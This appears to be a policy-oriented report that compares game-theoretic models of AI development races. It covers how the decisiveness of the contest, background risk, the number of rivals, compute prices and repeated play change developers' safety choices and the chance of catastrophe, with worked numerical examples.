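In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), each player chooses a level of looseness x from 0 to a maximum x̄. A higher x means fewer restrictions and a more powerful technology. If any player's x reaches a hidden threshold, a catastrophe hits everyone. F(x) is the chance that the threshold lies at or below x, so the chance of catastrophe depends only on the loosest player's x.

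If there is no catastrophe, the players compete for a prize. With two players, player 1 wins with probability

x₁^α / (x₁^α + x₂^α)

The number α measures how decisive the contest is. The winner is almost random if α is close to zero, while the player with slightly less restraint nearly always wins if α is very large.

The winner gets π, a loser who survives gets 0, and a catastrophe gives everyone −1, so π measures how much risk of catastrophe a player would accept to win. Polborn illustrates π = 0 with a remark by Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, that Nazi slavery would be better than risking the end of mankind. A player with π = 0.5 is much more reckless and would swap safe defeat for a gamble with a one-in-three chance of catastrophe and a two-in-three chance of victory.

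If p is a player's chance of winning when there is no catastrophe, its expected payoff is (1 − F)pπ − F. Adding 1 changes no decision and gives a more convenient form:

(1 − F) × (1 + pπ)

The first factor is the chance of survival. The second is the value of surviving, which consists of avoiding the catastrophe (worth 1) and having a chance at the prize.

Suppose that both players are at the same x and one considers loosening slightly. Its chance of winning rises at a rate of α/(4x), so it gains απ/(4x) per unit of extra looseness. The step also brings a marginal risk, the added chance of catastrophe given that none has happened so far. In symbols this is h(x) = F′(x)/(1 − F(x)). A catastrophe would cost the player everything that survival is worth, 1 + π/2. The step therefore fails to pay if

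απ / (4x) ≤ h(x) × (1 + π/2)

The gain and the loss both matter only if the players have survived so far, so the chance of that, 1 − F(x), cancels. Multiplying by x and dividing by the value of survival gives Polborn's condition for two players:

απ / (4 + 2π) ≤ x × h(x)

Polborn calls the right-hand side the survival elasticity, the percentage by which the chance of survival falls when x rises by 1%. In his example, raising x from 100 to 101 lowers the chance of survival from 60% to 58.8%, a fall of 2%, so the elasticity is 2. The left-hand side is the percentage by which the same 1% increase in looseness raises the value of surviving. Restraint can hold only where loosening would lower the chance of survival by at least as large a percentage as it would raise the value of surviving.

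The condition has the same form for more than two players. Polborn finds that extra rivals make the players more careful, but Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that splitting an industry among more firms raises the risk.

### A worked example

The calculations in this example are original to this report. Two players have π = 0.5 and α = 2, and the marginal risk is 0.5 per unit of x at every level, so the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−0.5x).

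| Looseness x of both players | Chance of catastrophe | Gain from loosening, per unit | Loss from loosening, per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10% | 1.25 | 0.625 |
| 0.3 | 14% | 0.83 | 0.625 |
| 0.4 | 18% | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| 0.5 | 22% | 0.50 | 0.625 |

Below 0.4, each player would gain by being slightly looser than the other. At 0.4 the gain no longer exceeds the loss.

This comparison covers only small steps, and a large jump might still pay. Polborn's full condition therefore compares x with every higher level y. With these numbers it requires

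1.25 × e^(−0.5x) ≥ e^(−0.5y) × (1 + 0.5y² / (x² + y²))

As y rises above x, each further step adds less to the chance of winning. The marginal risk stays the same, and the player has more to lose because it is more likely to win. If the first small step doesn't benefit the player, no larger jump does either. So 0.4 is the lowest level that passes the full test, which makes it the most cautious equilibrium.

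Doubling the marginal risk to 1 halves the players' looseness to 0.2, which is exactly enough to keep the chance of catastrophe at 18%. Polborn's own example has the same property. He lets F rise linearly, F = γx, so the marginal risk among survivors grows with x. Raising γ from 0.5 to 1 lowers x in the most cautious equilibrium from 1/3 to 1/6, and the chance of catastrophe stays at 17%.

This exact cancellation arises because the contest depends only on the ratio of the two players' looseness, so it should not be taken as a forecast. If the contest depended on the difference instead, with each unit of lead multiplying a player's odds of winning by e², loosening would gain 0.25 per unit at every level of x. At a marginal risk of 0.5, it would also lose 0.625 per unit, so the players could remain completely cautious. At a marginal risk below 0.2, they would loosen to the maximum. A higher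 marginal risk favours restraint in both versions, but the size of the effect depends on how looseness changes the odds of winning, which nobody has measured.

### Adding a background risk

Now add a background risk, a chance of catastrophe that the players' choices cannot change. Suppose that it is 30% and independent of the danger they create, perhaps because some third party is building its own system. Each player's payoff, in the convenient form, becomes

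0.7 × (1 − F) × (1 + pπ)

Every option is now worth 0.7 times as much as before, so their ranking is the same. The 0.7 also cancels from both sides of Polborn's full condition, so the result holds for large jumps as well as small steps. The players still choose 0.4, but their total risk has risen from 18% to 43% and their expected payoff has dropped from 0.02 to −0.28. Even a background risk of 90% would not make them more careful.

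With a 30% background risk, loosening restraint adds only 70% as much to the total chance of catastrophe, because in the other 30% of cases catastrophe would happen anyway. But a better chance at the prize is also worth only 70% as much, for the same reason.

An estimate that AI has a 40% chance of ending in disaster is therefore a poor guide to how much care developers will take. They would behave very differently if nearly all of that risk came from their last few shortcuts than if nearly all of it existed before they took any. In the LessWrong model of the race, raising the probability of doom turned a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, but in that model the first builder added all of the risk.

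The background risk cancels out only if it is independent of the risk from loosening. Suppose the 30 percentage points fell only on cases where the technology would have been safe at any setting. Fewer players would survive to enjoy a prize, but loosening would be as dangerous as before, so the most cautious equilibrium would tighten from 0.4 to about 0.26. If the background risk instead fell mainly on cases where loosening would have been fatal, the remaining cases would be safer, so the players would loosen more.

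It also matters whether the players can give up the technology altogether. If the 30% risk came from the technology itself and would vanish if nobody developed it, it would be a background risk when the players choose x but not when they decide whether to develop the technology. If both abandon it, each gets 0. With only the 18% risk, developing it is worth 0.02 to each, so both would rather go ahead. With the full 43%, it is worth −0.28, so they would rather both abandon it. Polborn quotes the historian Richard Rhodes's account of a limit on total risk. Compton would have halted the bomb project if calculations had put the chance of destroying the Earth above about three in a million. Such a limit makes sense for a test that either happens or doesn't, though Polborn dismisses the precision of the figure as fantasy.

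### Why the most reckless player decides

In Polborn's model, a player who is stricter than its rival gives up some chance of winning without becoming any safer, because the rival's looseness already determines the risk. It should therefore loosen until it matches the rival. In any equilibrium where players don't randomize, they all choose the same x, even if they value victory very differently.

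The most reckless player, the one with the highest π, determines how cautious that common level can be. Suppose one player in the example has π = 0.5 and the other has π = 0.1. The second would accept a level of about 0.1, but the first would move ahead of it there, so the most cautious equilibrium is still 0.4. Making the second player more careful doesn't change that equilibrium, but lowering the first player's π to 0.25 brings it down to 0.22.

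Maximal recklessness is also always an equilibrium. If the rival has removed every restriction, a player who keeps some only makes its own defeat more likely. In the example, every level from 0.4 up to the maximum is an equilibrium, and the condition gives only the lowest. Polborn cites the economist Jack Hirshleifer's argument that players would naturally settle on the best equilibrium, and notes that only the best one remains if they move in turn. In the example, the first mover does best by choosing 0.4, and the second matches it. This is reassuring only if the second mover can see what the first has done.

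All three conclusions rest on the assumption that only the loosest player matters. RAND's table has a similar feature, since the second country to accelerate adds no danger. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) considers two other possibilities: each player may have its own independent chance of causing a disaster, or only the winner may be able to cause one. Putting the numbers of the example into each version gives these results, which are also this text's own:

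| Who can cause the catastrophe | Looseness x when both choose the same | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| The loosest player | 0.4 or any higher level | 18% or more |
| Each player independently | 0.4 | 33% |
| Only the winner | 0.67 | 28% |

With independent risks, a player makes the world safer by tightening even if its rival is looser. Maximal recklessness is then no longer an equilibrium when x̄ is well above 0.4, and players with different values of π choose different levels. The rival's danger acts like a background risk, because it multiplies the player's survival chance by a number the player can't change. If only the winner can cause the catastrophe, players are looser, because extra looseness adds danger only when they win. A separate background risk of 30% leaves x unchanged in all three versions, so that result depends less on the model's assumptions than the claim that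 the most reckless player determines the risk.

### When a small lead wins everything

Polborn proves that for any positive prize, however small, there is some level of decisiveness above which maximal recklessness is the only equilibrium. In the example, the most cautious equilibrium is x = 0.2α, until it reaches the maximum. If the maximum is 2, it moves as follows:

| Decisiveness α | Chance of winning if 10% looser than the rival | Most cautious x | Chance of catastrophe |
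|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 0.4 | 18% |
| 5 | 62% | 1.0 | 39% |
| 10 | 72% | 2.0 | 63% |

The marginal risk is 0.5 in every row, but a player's gain from one more step changes. At α = 10, restraint disappears, even though a developer 10% looser than its rival still loses more than a quarter of the time.

When the prize is trivial, the theorem rules out restraint only in a much stranger contest. If π is 0.01, α must reach about 400, and a player 1% looser than its rival would then win 98% of the time. Polborn is right that a race can be deadly even when victory is worth very little, but few real competitions are decided by such small differences. He also notes that the theorem fails if x is a costly investment and the cost of each further step is high enough.

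A 2018 forum post, *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, examines the extreme case, in which two teams with equal resources divide them between safety and capabilities, and whichever puts more into capabilities is certain to win. A team that is just behind can then turn certain defeat into certain victory by moving a tiny amount out of safety, which adds only a correspondingly small danger. Each team therefore wants to keep slightly outspending the other on capabilities, and safety budgets collapse. According to the post, this happens even if a team would much prefer its rival's safe AI to an unsafe one.

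The post then replaces the jump with a smooth chance of winning. Let f be a team's chance of winning, s₁ the chance that its AI is safe and s₂ the chance that its rival's is. A safe AI is worth a to the team if it wins and b if the rival wins, and an unsafe AI is worth 0. The expected value is

f × a × s₁ + (1 − f) × b × s₂

Moving resources out of safety raises f and lowers s₁. It pays only if

(percentage fall in s₁) / (percentage rise in f) < 1 − (b × s₂) / (a × s₁)

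The right-hand side is the share of value that the team would lose if the rival won instead. Suppose that a small shift raises the chance of winning from 50% to 51%, a relative rise of 2%, and lowers the chance of a safe AI from 80% to 79.2%, a relative fall of 1%. The ratio is 0.5. If the rival is equally safe and its success would be worth 60% as much as the team's own, the right-hand side is 0.4, which is less than the ratio, so the team shouldn't make the shift. If the rival's success would be worth only 30% as much, the right-hand side is 0.7, so the team should make it. In the version with the jump, the percentage fall in safety is close to zero while the rise in f is large, so the team always gains by cutting safety.

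A smooth contest can make it unwise to match a reckless rival. In one of the post's cases, a team can give up safety at a steady rate until it is as reckless as its rival and has an even chance of winning. The team doesn't mind which side builds a safe AI. After a commenter corrected the post's original answer, the author agreed that the team should stop cutting safety once its chance of winning reaches 25%. Beyond that point, the higher chance of winning doesn't make up for the added risk that the team's own AI is unsafe.

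The post's author found a very similar jump in an influential older model, *Racing to the Precipice* by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, which also allows for more than two teams and for partial knowledge of rivals' abilities. Oddly, teams in their model take more risks when they know more about each other's abilities. Another commenter traced this to the jump, since a leader who knows exactly how far ahead it is can cut safety just far enough to be certain of winning. Uncertainty about who is ahead makes the jump less sharp. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) let decisiveness vary and found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous.

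*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) illustrates how large the effect could be. In its model, three AI companies each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making their models more capable. In the main version, a one-year head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5, the companies choose a share of 50%, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Halving the contest's sensitivity to head starts lowers the share to 8% and the chance of catastrophe to 49%. Doubling the original sensitivity raises them to 95% and 81%. The second change is smaller partly because the model caps the share at 95%. Gan presents these numbers as a scenario, not as estimates. The 75% comes from another group's scenario, and Gan set the sensitivity so that the companies would choose 50%, so the direction of the change is more trustworthy than the figures.

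The companies in Gan's model also respond to marginal risk, which he measures by how much danger one more month of delay would remove. At the 50% share, the extra safety knowledge from a month's delay reduces the accumulated hazard by about 0.11, but longer exposure to dangerous systems adds back about 0.03. Without safety learning, delay would only lengthen the exposure and increase the hazard. So a risk that the players can't reduce at any given moment is not a background risk if waiting exposes them to more of it.

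### What two actions would have hidden

Each row below uses the worked example, still with α = 2 and a marginal risk of 0.5, but limits the players to two levels of x. The payoffs were calculated for this report.

| Levels allowed | Both strict | Looser player, if only one loosens | Stricter player, if only one loosens | Both loose | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or 0.2 | 0.189 | 0.267 | −0.005 | 0.131 | Prisoner's dilemma |
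| 0.4 or 0.8 | 0.023 | −0.062 | −0.263 | −0.162 | Stag hunt |
| 0.1 or 2 | 0.189 | −0.449 | −0.632 | −0.540 | Stag hunt |

All three rows have the same players, prize and danger. The modeller's choice of which two levels to compare alone determines whether the game is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. People who disagree about which game describes the AI race may therefore agree about the race itself but be comparing different pairs of levels.

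The last row is the most misleading because it leaves out the levels between 0.1 and 2. When those are available, each player would rather be at 0.2 than at 0.1, and the incentive to loosen continues until both reach 0.4, where the chance of catastrophe is 18%. Without them, two players who trust each other seem able to stay at 0.1, where the chance is only 5%, because a leap to 2 would be ruinous.

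Roussel and colleagues defend their choice of two actions by arguing that governments decide in coarse steps, either pausing completely or racing. This fits an outright legal ban on a technology reasonably well. It fits the pause in their model less well, because work continues there with maximum attention to safety, and a country could skip one test or shorten one review without openly ending the pause. Restraint at 0.1 is stable only if something prevents those small steps or makes them as disadvantageous as a large one.

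## Do more rivals or more resources raise the danger?

Governments cannot easily make a company or a foreign state less eager to win a race for AI, but they have some influence over how many developers take part and what those developers can spend. Competition authorities allow or block mergers. Export controls, taxes and subsidies affect who can buy computing power, or compute, and at what price.

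Simple models give conflicting results on whether more rivals make a race more dangerous. In Polborn's model, extra rivals make players more careful, so the race is most dangerous with two players. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, the danger is greater when the industry is split among more firms. The models differ in how an extra rival changes the marginal gain and marginal cost of taking a shortcut.

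### Racing to the precipice

Most later work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the first AI. The risk then depends only on the winner's safety level. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

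A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's working AI is worth 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Giving up all safety adds 1 to a team's score, so μ measures how much skill matters compared with skimping on safety.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, however many rivals it has. Winning instead of losing is worth s − (1 − e)s, or se, so the shortcut gains it εse/μ. The added danger matters to the team only if it wins, so the shortcut costs it ε/n. The two are equal when

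s = μ / (en)

or the team chooses full safety if this exceeds 1. With μ and e both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. An extra rival leaves the gain from a shortcut unchanged but lowers its expected cost, because each team is less likely to be the one that builds the AI.

If every team's capability is public, the most capable team wins, and its safety depends on its lead Δ over the runner-up. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up must cut its own safety to s − Δ. Its payoff would then be s − Δ, compared with (1 − e)s if it lets the leader win. The runner-up prefers to let the leader win as long as s is no higher than Δ/e, so the leader chooses Δ/e, or full safety if its lead is larger than e. With a lead of 0.2 and e = 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of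 disaster. Adding teams shrinks the average lead, which raises the risk.

A team that knows only its own capability, x, chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), up to 1. At any given capability, extra rivals make a team less safe. But the best of many teams is usually very capable, and very capable teams can afford to be safe. The formulas in the paper give these risks at e = 1:

| μ | What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
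|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 50% | 80% |
| 1 | Its own capability | 67% | 83% |
| 1 | Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% |
| 4 | Nothing | 0% | 20% |
| 4 | Its own capability | 8% | 33% |
| 4 | Everyone's capability | 23% | 45% |
| 10 | Nothing | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | Its own capability | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| 10 | Everyone's capability | 10% | 22% |

Five teams are safer than two in only one row, where skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. At e = 1, the reversal happens at a μ of about 7.3. Armstrong and colleagues see little practical use for it, because anyone who split up a team would have to ensure the parts did not remember each other's capabilities.

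### Why Polborn finds two rivals the worst number

In Polborn's model the loosest player determines the chance of catastrophe, so a shortcut can kill the player that takes it even if someone else would have won the race. With N players, restraint at a looseness of x can hold only if

(N − 1)απ / (N² + Nπ) ≤ x × h(x)

As before, α is the decisiveness of the contest, π the value of the prize and h(x) the marginal risk. The left-hand side measures the temptation to loosen slightly. Extra rivals reduce it because a small step then has less effect on a player's chance of winning. That effect is proportional to (N − 1)/N², which is 0.25 with two players, 0.22 with three and 0.09 with ten. The expected loss from the step falls much less. In a catastrophe the player loses its survival, worth 1, and its expected prize, π/N, and only the expected prize shrinks as rivals are added.

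If the prize is large enough, though, that shrinking part matters. Polborn proves his result for π up to 1, and a short calculation for this report tests what happens above that. The temptation is proportional to π/(4 + 2π) with two players and to 2π/(9 + 3π) with three. The second is smaller only if

8 + 4π < 9 + 3π

which simplifies to π < 1. So a third player makes the others more careful only if π is below 1, has no effect at exactly 1, and makes them more reckless above it. A formula in Polborn's appendix extends the comparison. Adding a player to N others reduces the temptation only if π is below N² − N − 1, which is 5 for a fourth player and 11 for a fifth. The worst number of rivals is therefore three when π is between 1 and 5, and four when it is between 5 and 11.

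Polborn considers the limit of 1 mild because a player with π = 1 would be indifferent between safe defeat and a coin toss between victory and catastrophe, and he expects almost everyone to refuse that bet. This is persuasive if the catastrophe is human extinction. But he also allows the catastrophe to be a lesser disaster, such as AI quickly replacing most jobs, and a government in a bitter rivalry might well accept a coin toss between that and a decisive victory.

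The next table, also calculated for this report, shows results for the two values of π and then for different assumptions about who can cause the catastrophe. The calculations set α at 1, so a player's chance of winning is proportional to its looseness, and keep the marginal risk constant.

| Players | Only the loosest matters, π = 0.5 | Only the loosest matters, π = 3 | Each can cause a catastrophe independently, π = 0.5 |
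|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 26% | 18% |
| 3 | 9% | 28% | 25% |
| 5 | 7% | 26% | 30% |
| 10 | 4% | 19% | 35% |

In the last column, each player is exactly as careful as in the first, and becomes more careful as rivals join. Total risk still rises, because the number of players grows faster than each player's carelessness shrinks. Polborn's result that rivals behave more cautiously can therefore be right even where his conclusion about total risk is wrong.

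A single developer would take no risk in any of the three columns, since it wins however careful it is. The largest change in the first column comes with the second player, and further players change the result only slightly. Polborn's proof also considers only small steps. Allowing larger steps changes nothing in this table, but in an extremely decisive contest (α = 30 and π = 0.9) it makes three rivals very slightly worse than two.

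### Adding a company or dividing an industry

Gan's model of AI companies can give either answer, depending on how an extra company changes the total danger. A company in his model slows down only if a month's delay removes at least a certain amount of hazard, which he calls its hurdle, so a higher hurdle makes the race faster.

In his main version, the industry's total hazard at a given speed is the same however many companies there are. Each of N companies causes one Nth of it, so the more companies there are, the less each bears of the danger it adds by speeding up. As the number of companies goes from two to three to four, the hurdle rises from 5.0% to 8.3% to 10.6% a month. The share of compute that each company spends on capability research rises from 11% to 50% to the model's cap of 95%, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 53% to 75% to 81%.

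In Gan's other version, each company brings its own fixed amount of danger. The part of the hurdle that comes from competition is proportional to Polborn's expression for temptation, with the prize worth three times as much as surviving without it (π = 3). This part peaks at three companies, as the calculation above predicts. Putting Gan's numbers into his formula gives hurdles of 7.5%, 8.3%, 8.0% and 7.5% for two, three, four and five companies. A fourth or fifth company makes the others slow down slightly, but it also adds its own danger, and Gan finds that total risk still rises in each case he calculated, from one company to five.

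The number of companies also affects whether one company's restraint spreads. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect a firm that convincingly commits to moving slowly to lead its competitors to slow down too, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of them work. In Gan's model of N companies, rivals slow down in response to a small slowdown only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times as valuable as surviving without it. With two companies they always do. With three the prize must be more than three times as valuable, and with four more than eight times. If the prize is below the threshold, one company's restraint makes the others speed up.

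More competition doesn't necessarily make companies deploy AI sooner, because rivals can also give a company a reason to wait. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that a first-mover advantage can lead companies to deploy AI too early, especially if their systems are technically similar. But a company may also hold back to free-ride on its rivals' experiments, and then too few companies enter the market.

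### Racing for a prize that is expected to do harm

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues study firms that divide scarce resources between safety and speed, which improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first. If a fixed amount of resources is spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Gan points out that his comparison is different because each company he adds brings its own compute. Breaking up a large developer resembles the first case, while the arrival of a well-funded newcomer resembles the second.

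Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical number of firms, below which firms expect to benefit from AGI and above which they keep racing even though AGI has negative expected value. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. If the number of firms is below the critical number, extra resources can also make AGI safer when it arrives, as UChicago Harris explains, because developers can spend more on both speed and safety. If it is above, extra resources make AGI more dangerous.

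A small model made up for this report, which is not theirs, reproduces this pattern. Each of n firms has resources R and spends a share p of them on speed. One unit spent on speed gives a 5% chance of reaching AGI each year, and firms discount the future at 5% a year. The first AGI causes doom with probability p, where p is the winner's share. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 0 to the others, and doom costs every firm 1. If all firms choose the same p, each expects

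U = (p(1 − p) − np²) / (1/R + np)

No firm wants to change its own p when

1 − 4p = U

The left-hand side is what a firm gains by moving slightly faster, after allowing for the added danger. The right-hand side is what it loses if the race ends, which is the value of being in an ongoing race.

More resources shorten the wait for AGI. If firms expect to benefit from AGI, a shorter wait raises U, so p must fall for the two sides to stay equal. Firms can take more care because they have less delay to fear. If they expect AGI to harm them, they benefit from the delay, so shortening it makes U more negative and p rises.

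| Firms | Chance of doom, R = 1 | Chance of doom, R = 10 | Expected payoff, R = 1 | Expected payoff, R = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24% | 21% | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 25% | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 27% | 29% | −0.09 | −0.16 |

The critical number of firms here is three. For other payoffs, it is 2 plus the value of a safe win divided by the harm from doom. If doom is ten times as bad as a safe win is good, the critical number is 2.1, so extra resources make any race between three or more firms more dangerous. In the model, dividing 20 units of resources among six firms instead of two also raises the chance of doom from 21% to 29%, which is consistent with what Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude about splitting up an industry.

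With six firms and R = 10, all would be better off if nobody built AGI. But a firm that dropped out alone would expect a payoff of −0.27 instead of −0.16, because it would have no chance of winning and would still suffer any doom the other five caused. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the paper's authors, gave UChicago Harris essentially this explanation of why some AI executives warn of catastrophe while investing billions in the race. It would also explain why a firm might sincerely ask for regulation that binds everyone. However, a firm that expects to profit and wants to look responsible might behave the same way, so this behaviour is weak evidence that the industry has passed the critical number.

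*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further, concluding from a model of when to deploy AGI that a worse catastrophe deters nobody. The loss from catastrophe appears in every player's payoff but cancels out of the condition that determines the timing. Like the mooring fee in the fishing game, this loss cancels only if a player bears it whatever it does. In the small model above, a firm's choice does change the danger, so the size of the catastrophe matters. If each of the six firms loses 10 instead of 1 in a catastrophe, they still race, but they shift so much towards safety that the chance of catastrophe drops from 29% to 6%.

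### Cheaper compute

Having more resources can mean having a larger budget or paying a lower price, and these can have different effects. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, each firm divides a given stock of resources. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, each developer buys as much compute as it likes at a given price. A discount on each unit would change the outcome in the second model, but a lump-sum grant would not, because it would not affect what the next unit of compute costs or achieves.

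The developer divides its compute between performance and safety. Performance decides its chance of winning and follows the formula

performance = B × (compute spent on performance)^b

The odds that its system does not cause a disaster are

odds of safety = A × (compute spent on safety)^a / performance^θ

A and B measure how productive the developer is, while a and b measure how quickly safety and performance improve with compute. The number θ measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable. When developers are identical, a higher price of compute makes a disaster less likely if and only if

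θ > a/b

and a lower price then makes one more likely.

Suppose that a and b are both 0.5, so that four times the compute doubles whatever it is spent on, and that compute becomes cheap enough for each developer to use four times as much for both purposes. Performance doubles. The extra safety work doubles the odds of safety, but the higher performance divides them by 2^θ. If the odds were 4 to 1 at first, the results are:

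| θ | New odds of safety | Chance that one developer's system is safe | Chance that both of two developers' systems are safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.7 to 1 | up from 80% to 85% | up from 64% to 72% |
| 1 | 4 to 1 | still 80% | still 64% |
| 2 | 2 to 1 | down from 80% to 67% | down from 64% to 44% |

At θ = 2, each developer does more safety work than before, yet its system is more dangerous. This illustration assumes a fixed split between safety and performance, which a real developer might change. The paper solves the full game by computer for many combinations of values and finds the same dividing line, but it does not prove the rule.

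The answer to the policy question therefore depends on θ, a technical quantity about which little is known. The paper cites work from 2021 and 2022 in which language models' scores on some safety tests improved with compute, but notes that researchers had studied this far less than performance. Results from systems that could not do much harm may also be a poor guide to the effort needed to make far more capable ones safe.

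In the model, subsidizing one developer with a large enough discount can make the probability of disaster arbitrarily small, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can concentrate on safety. A modest discount may instead raise that probability by intensifying a close race. Even a discount for the more safety-conscious developer can raise it if that developer is only slightly more careful than its rival. The result for very large discounts also assumes that performance has no value beyond winning. A developer that profits from a more capable system even without rivals would still devote some attention to performance.

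### Should rivals know how strong the others are?

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a race is safest when the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, and with high enmity public information is at least as dangerous as private information. With low enmity and a small role for skill, public information can be safer than private. For two teams with enmity (e) and the role of skill (μ) both at 0.5, their formulas give a 78% chance of disaster if each team knows only its own capability and 67% if everyone knows everything. When a small lead no longer guarantees victory, as in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, learning each other's capabilities makes rivals compete less if they are far apart and more if they are close. In the summary given by *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, which shares two authors with that work, revealing capabilities lowers the risk unless rivalry is intense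 and cutting corners almost guarantees victory. Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information is therefore a poor reason for secrecy in a race where luck matters.

### What policymakers can use

A regulator deciding whether two of five AI developers may merge needs to know which model fits the danger, rather than how many models favour each answer. In the table based on Polborn's condition, with π at 0.5, going from five players to four raises the risk from 7% to 8% if only the loosest player matters, but lowers it from 30% to 28% if each player can cause a catastrophe independently. The second assumption better fits an AI that escapes from any careless laboratory. The regulator would also need to know whether the merged company would keep both developers' compute, and what it would do with it.

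Both changes have a small effect compared with the prize. With five players and only the least careful one mattering, the risk rises from 7% when π is 0.5 to 26% when it is 3. These percentages are illustrative, but in Polborn's, Armstrong and colleagues' and Gan's models too, developers take fewer risks when they have less to gain by beating a rival. Those models differ on the number of rivals, who can cause a disaster and how a lead turns into victory, so their shared result is some evidence that the effect is real.

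*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) examines a policy that works this way. Developers promise in advance to donate a share of any enormous profits from AI to good causes. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this has the same effect on behaviour as lower enmity, because less depends on who wins. If e is 1, the winner gives away half, and each developer considers the donated money 20% as bad as a disaster, effective enmity falls to 0.56. With two developers, μ = 1 and public capabilities, this lowers the average chance of disaster from 67% to 45%. However, the promise has to be credible, and a company that had just won such a race might be powerful enough to break it.

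The models also all imply that a developer with no serious rivals would be the most careful, but policymakers should trust this shared result less. Armstrong and colleagues, Polborn and Gan all leave out what a company or state might do to everyone else once it alone controlled such a technology. Gan says that his coordinated outcome ignores consumers' interests and losses outside the companies. A case for monopoly based on these models would therefore ignore these possible harms.

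Whether higher compute prices reduce the danger depends on the model and its parameters. In one model, a general tax on compute makes disaster less likely only if θ is high enough. In another, cutting each firm's resources helps only if there are enough firms. A government that knows neither θ nor the critical number of firms can still use the models to decide what to measure before it acts, starting with whether the safety work a system needs grows faster than its capabilities.

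## Racing or pausing over time

The models so far are one-shot, meaning each player chooses its speed or its level of safety only once. They leave out the chance to respond to rivals and the accumulation of progress. In a real race, which takes years, a developer can slow down, watch what its rivals do and speed up again if they don't follow, and what it built last year still counts.

### RAND's repeated race

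Abraham and colleagues extend their two-speed race to an indefinite number of rounds. With probability p, AGI doesn't arrive in a given round, each country collects an interim return from ordinary progress in AI, and the game continues. With probability 1 − p, AGI arrives and the countries receive the payoffs of the one-shot table. A country's interim return depends on its own pace and its rival's:

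| A country's own pace | Return if its rival holds back | Return if its rival speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | C | E |
| Accelerated | F | D |

In the first version, each country commits itself to one pace until AGI arrives. It can expect p/(1 − p) rounds of interim returns before then. As in the one-shot game, accelerating against a slow rival brings a country s = (0.5 − x)(A − B) and costs it c. Mutual restraint is an equilibrium if

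(1 − p)/p × (s − c) < C − F

The left-hand side is the net gain from accelerating, spread over the rounds before AGI. The right-hand side is the interim return that a lone accelerator gives up in each of those rounds.

With the values that made the one-shot game a prisoner's dilemma (A = 100, B = 20, x = 0.3 and c = 10), s is 16. If p is 0.9 and the interim returns are C = 3, D = 2, E = 1 and F = 4, the left-hand side is 0.67 and the right-hand side is −1, so restraint fails. Restraint would hold only if the baseline returned at least 0.67 more per round than accelerating alone, perhaps because rushing draws engineers away from products that already make money.

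In the second version, countries can react to each other. Under a strategy called grim trigger, both keep to the baseline until one accelerates, and from then on both accelerate. With the same numbers, a country compares these expected payoffs:

| | Hold back for good | Accelerate now and race from then on |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff when AGI arrives, at equal speeds | 60 | 50 |
| Head start, if AGI arrives in this round | 0 | 1.6 |
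| Interim returns | 27 | 19.8 |
| **Total** | **87** | **71.4** |

Restraint is now easy to sustain, although the one-shot race is a prisoner's dilemma. The head start is worth 16, but the country benefits only if AGI arrives before the rival responds, which has a 10% chance. The danger from racing, however, lasts until AGI arrives.

Setting all the interim returns equal isolates this effect. If the rival needs k rounds to notice and respond, restraint holds when c is greater than (1 − pᵏ)s, which gives these thresholds:

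| Rounds before the rival responds | Chance that AGI arrives first | Restraint holds if c is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.6 |
| 3 | 27% | 4.3 |
| 10 | 65% | 10.4 |
| It never responds | 100% | 16 |

The last row gives the same threshold as the one-shot game. A single simultaneous choice is therefore a reasonable model of a long race only when nobody can see what anyone else is doing.

Restraint also depends on nobody knowing when the race will end. Abraham and colleagues point out that if the countries in a repeated prisoner's dilemma knew which round was the last, they would accelerate in it, then also in the round before, and so on back to the first. They assume that p, the chance of AGI in a single round, is fixed, and list this as a limitation. In the example with equal interim returns, restraint breaks down once p passes 62.5%. If p rose over time and both countries knew in advance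 when it would pass that level, the same backward reasoning could lead them to accelerate in earlier rounds too.

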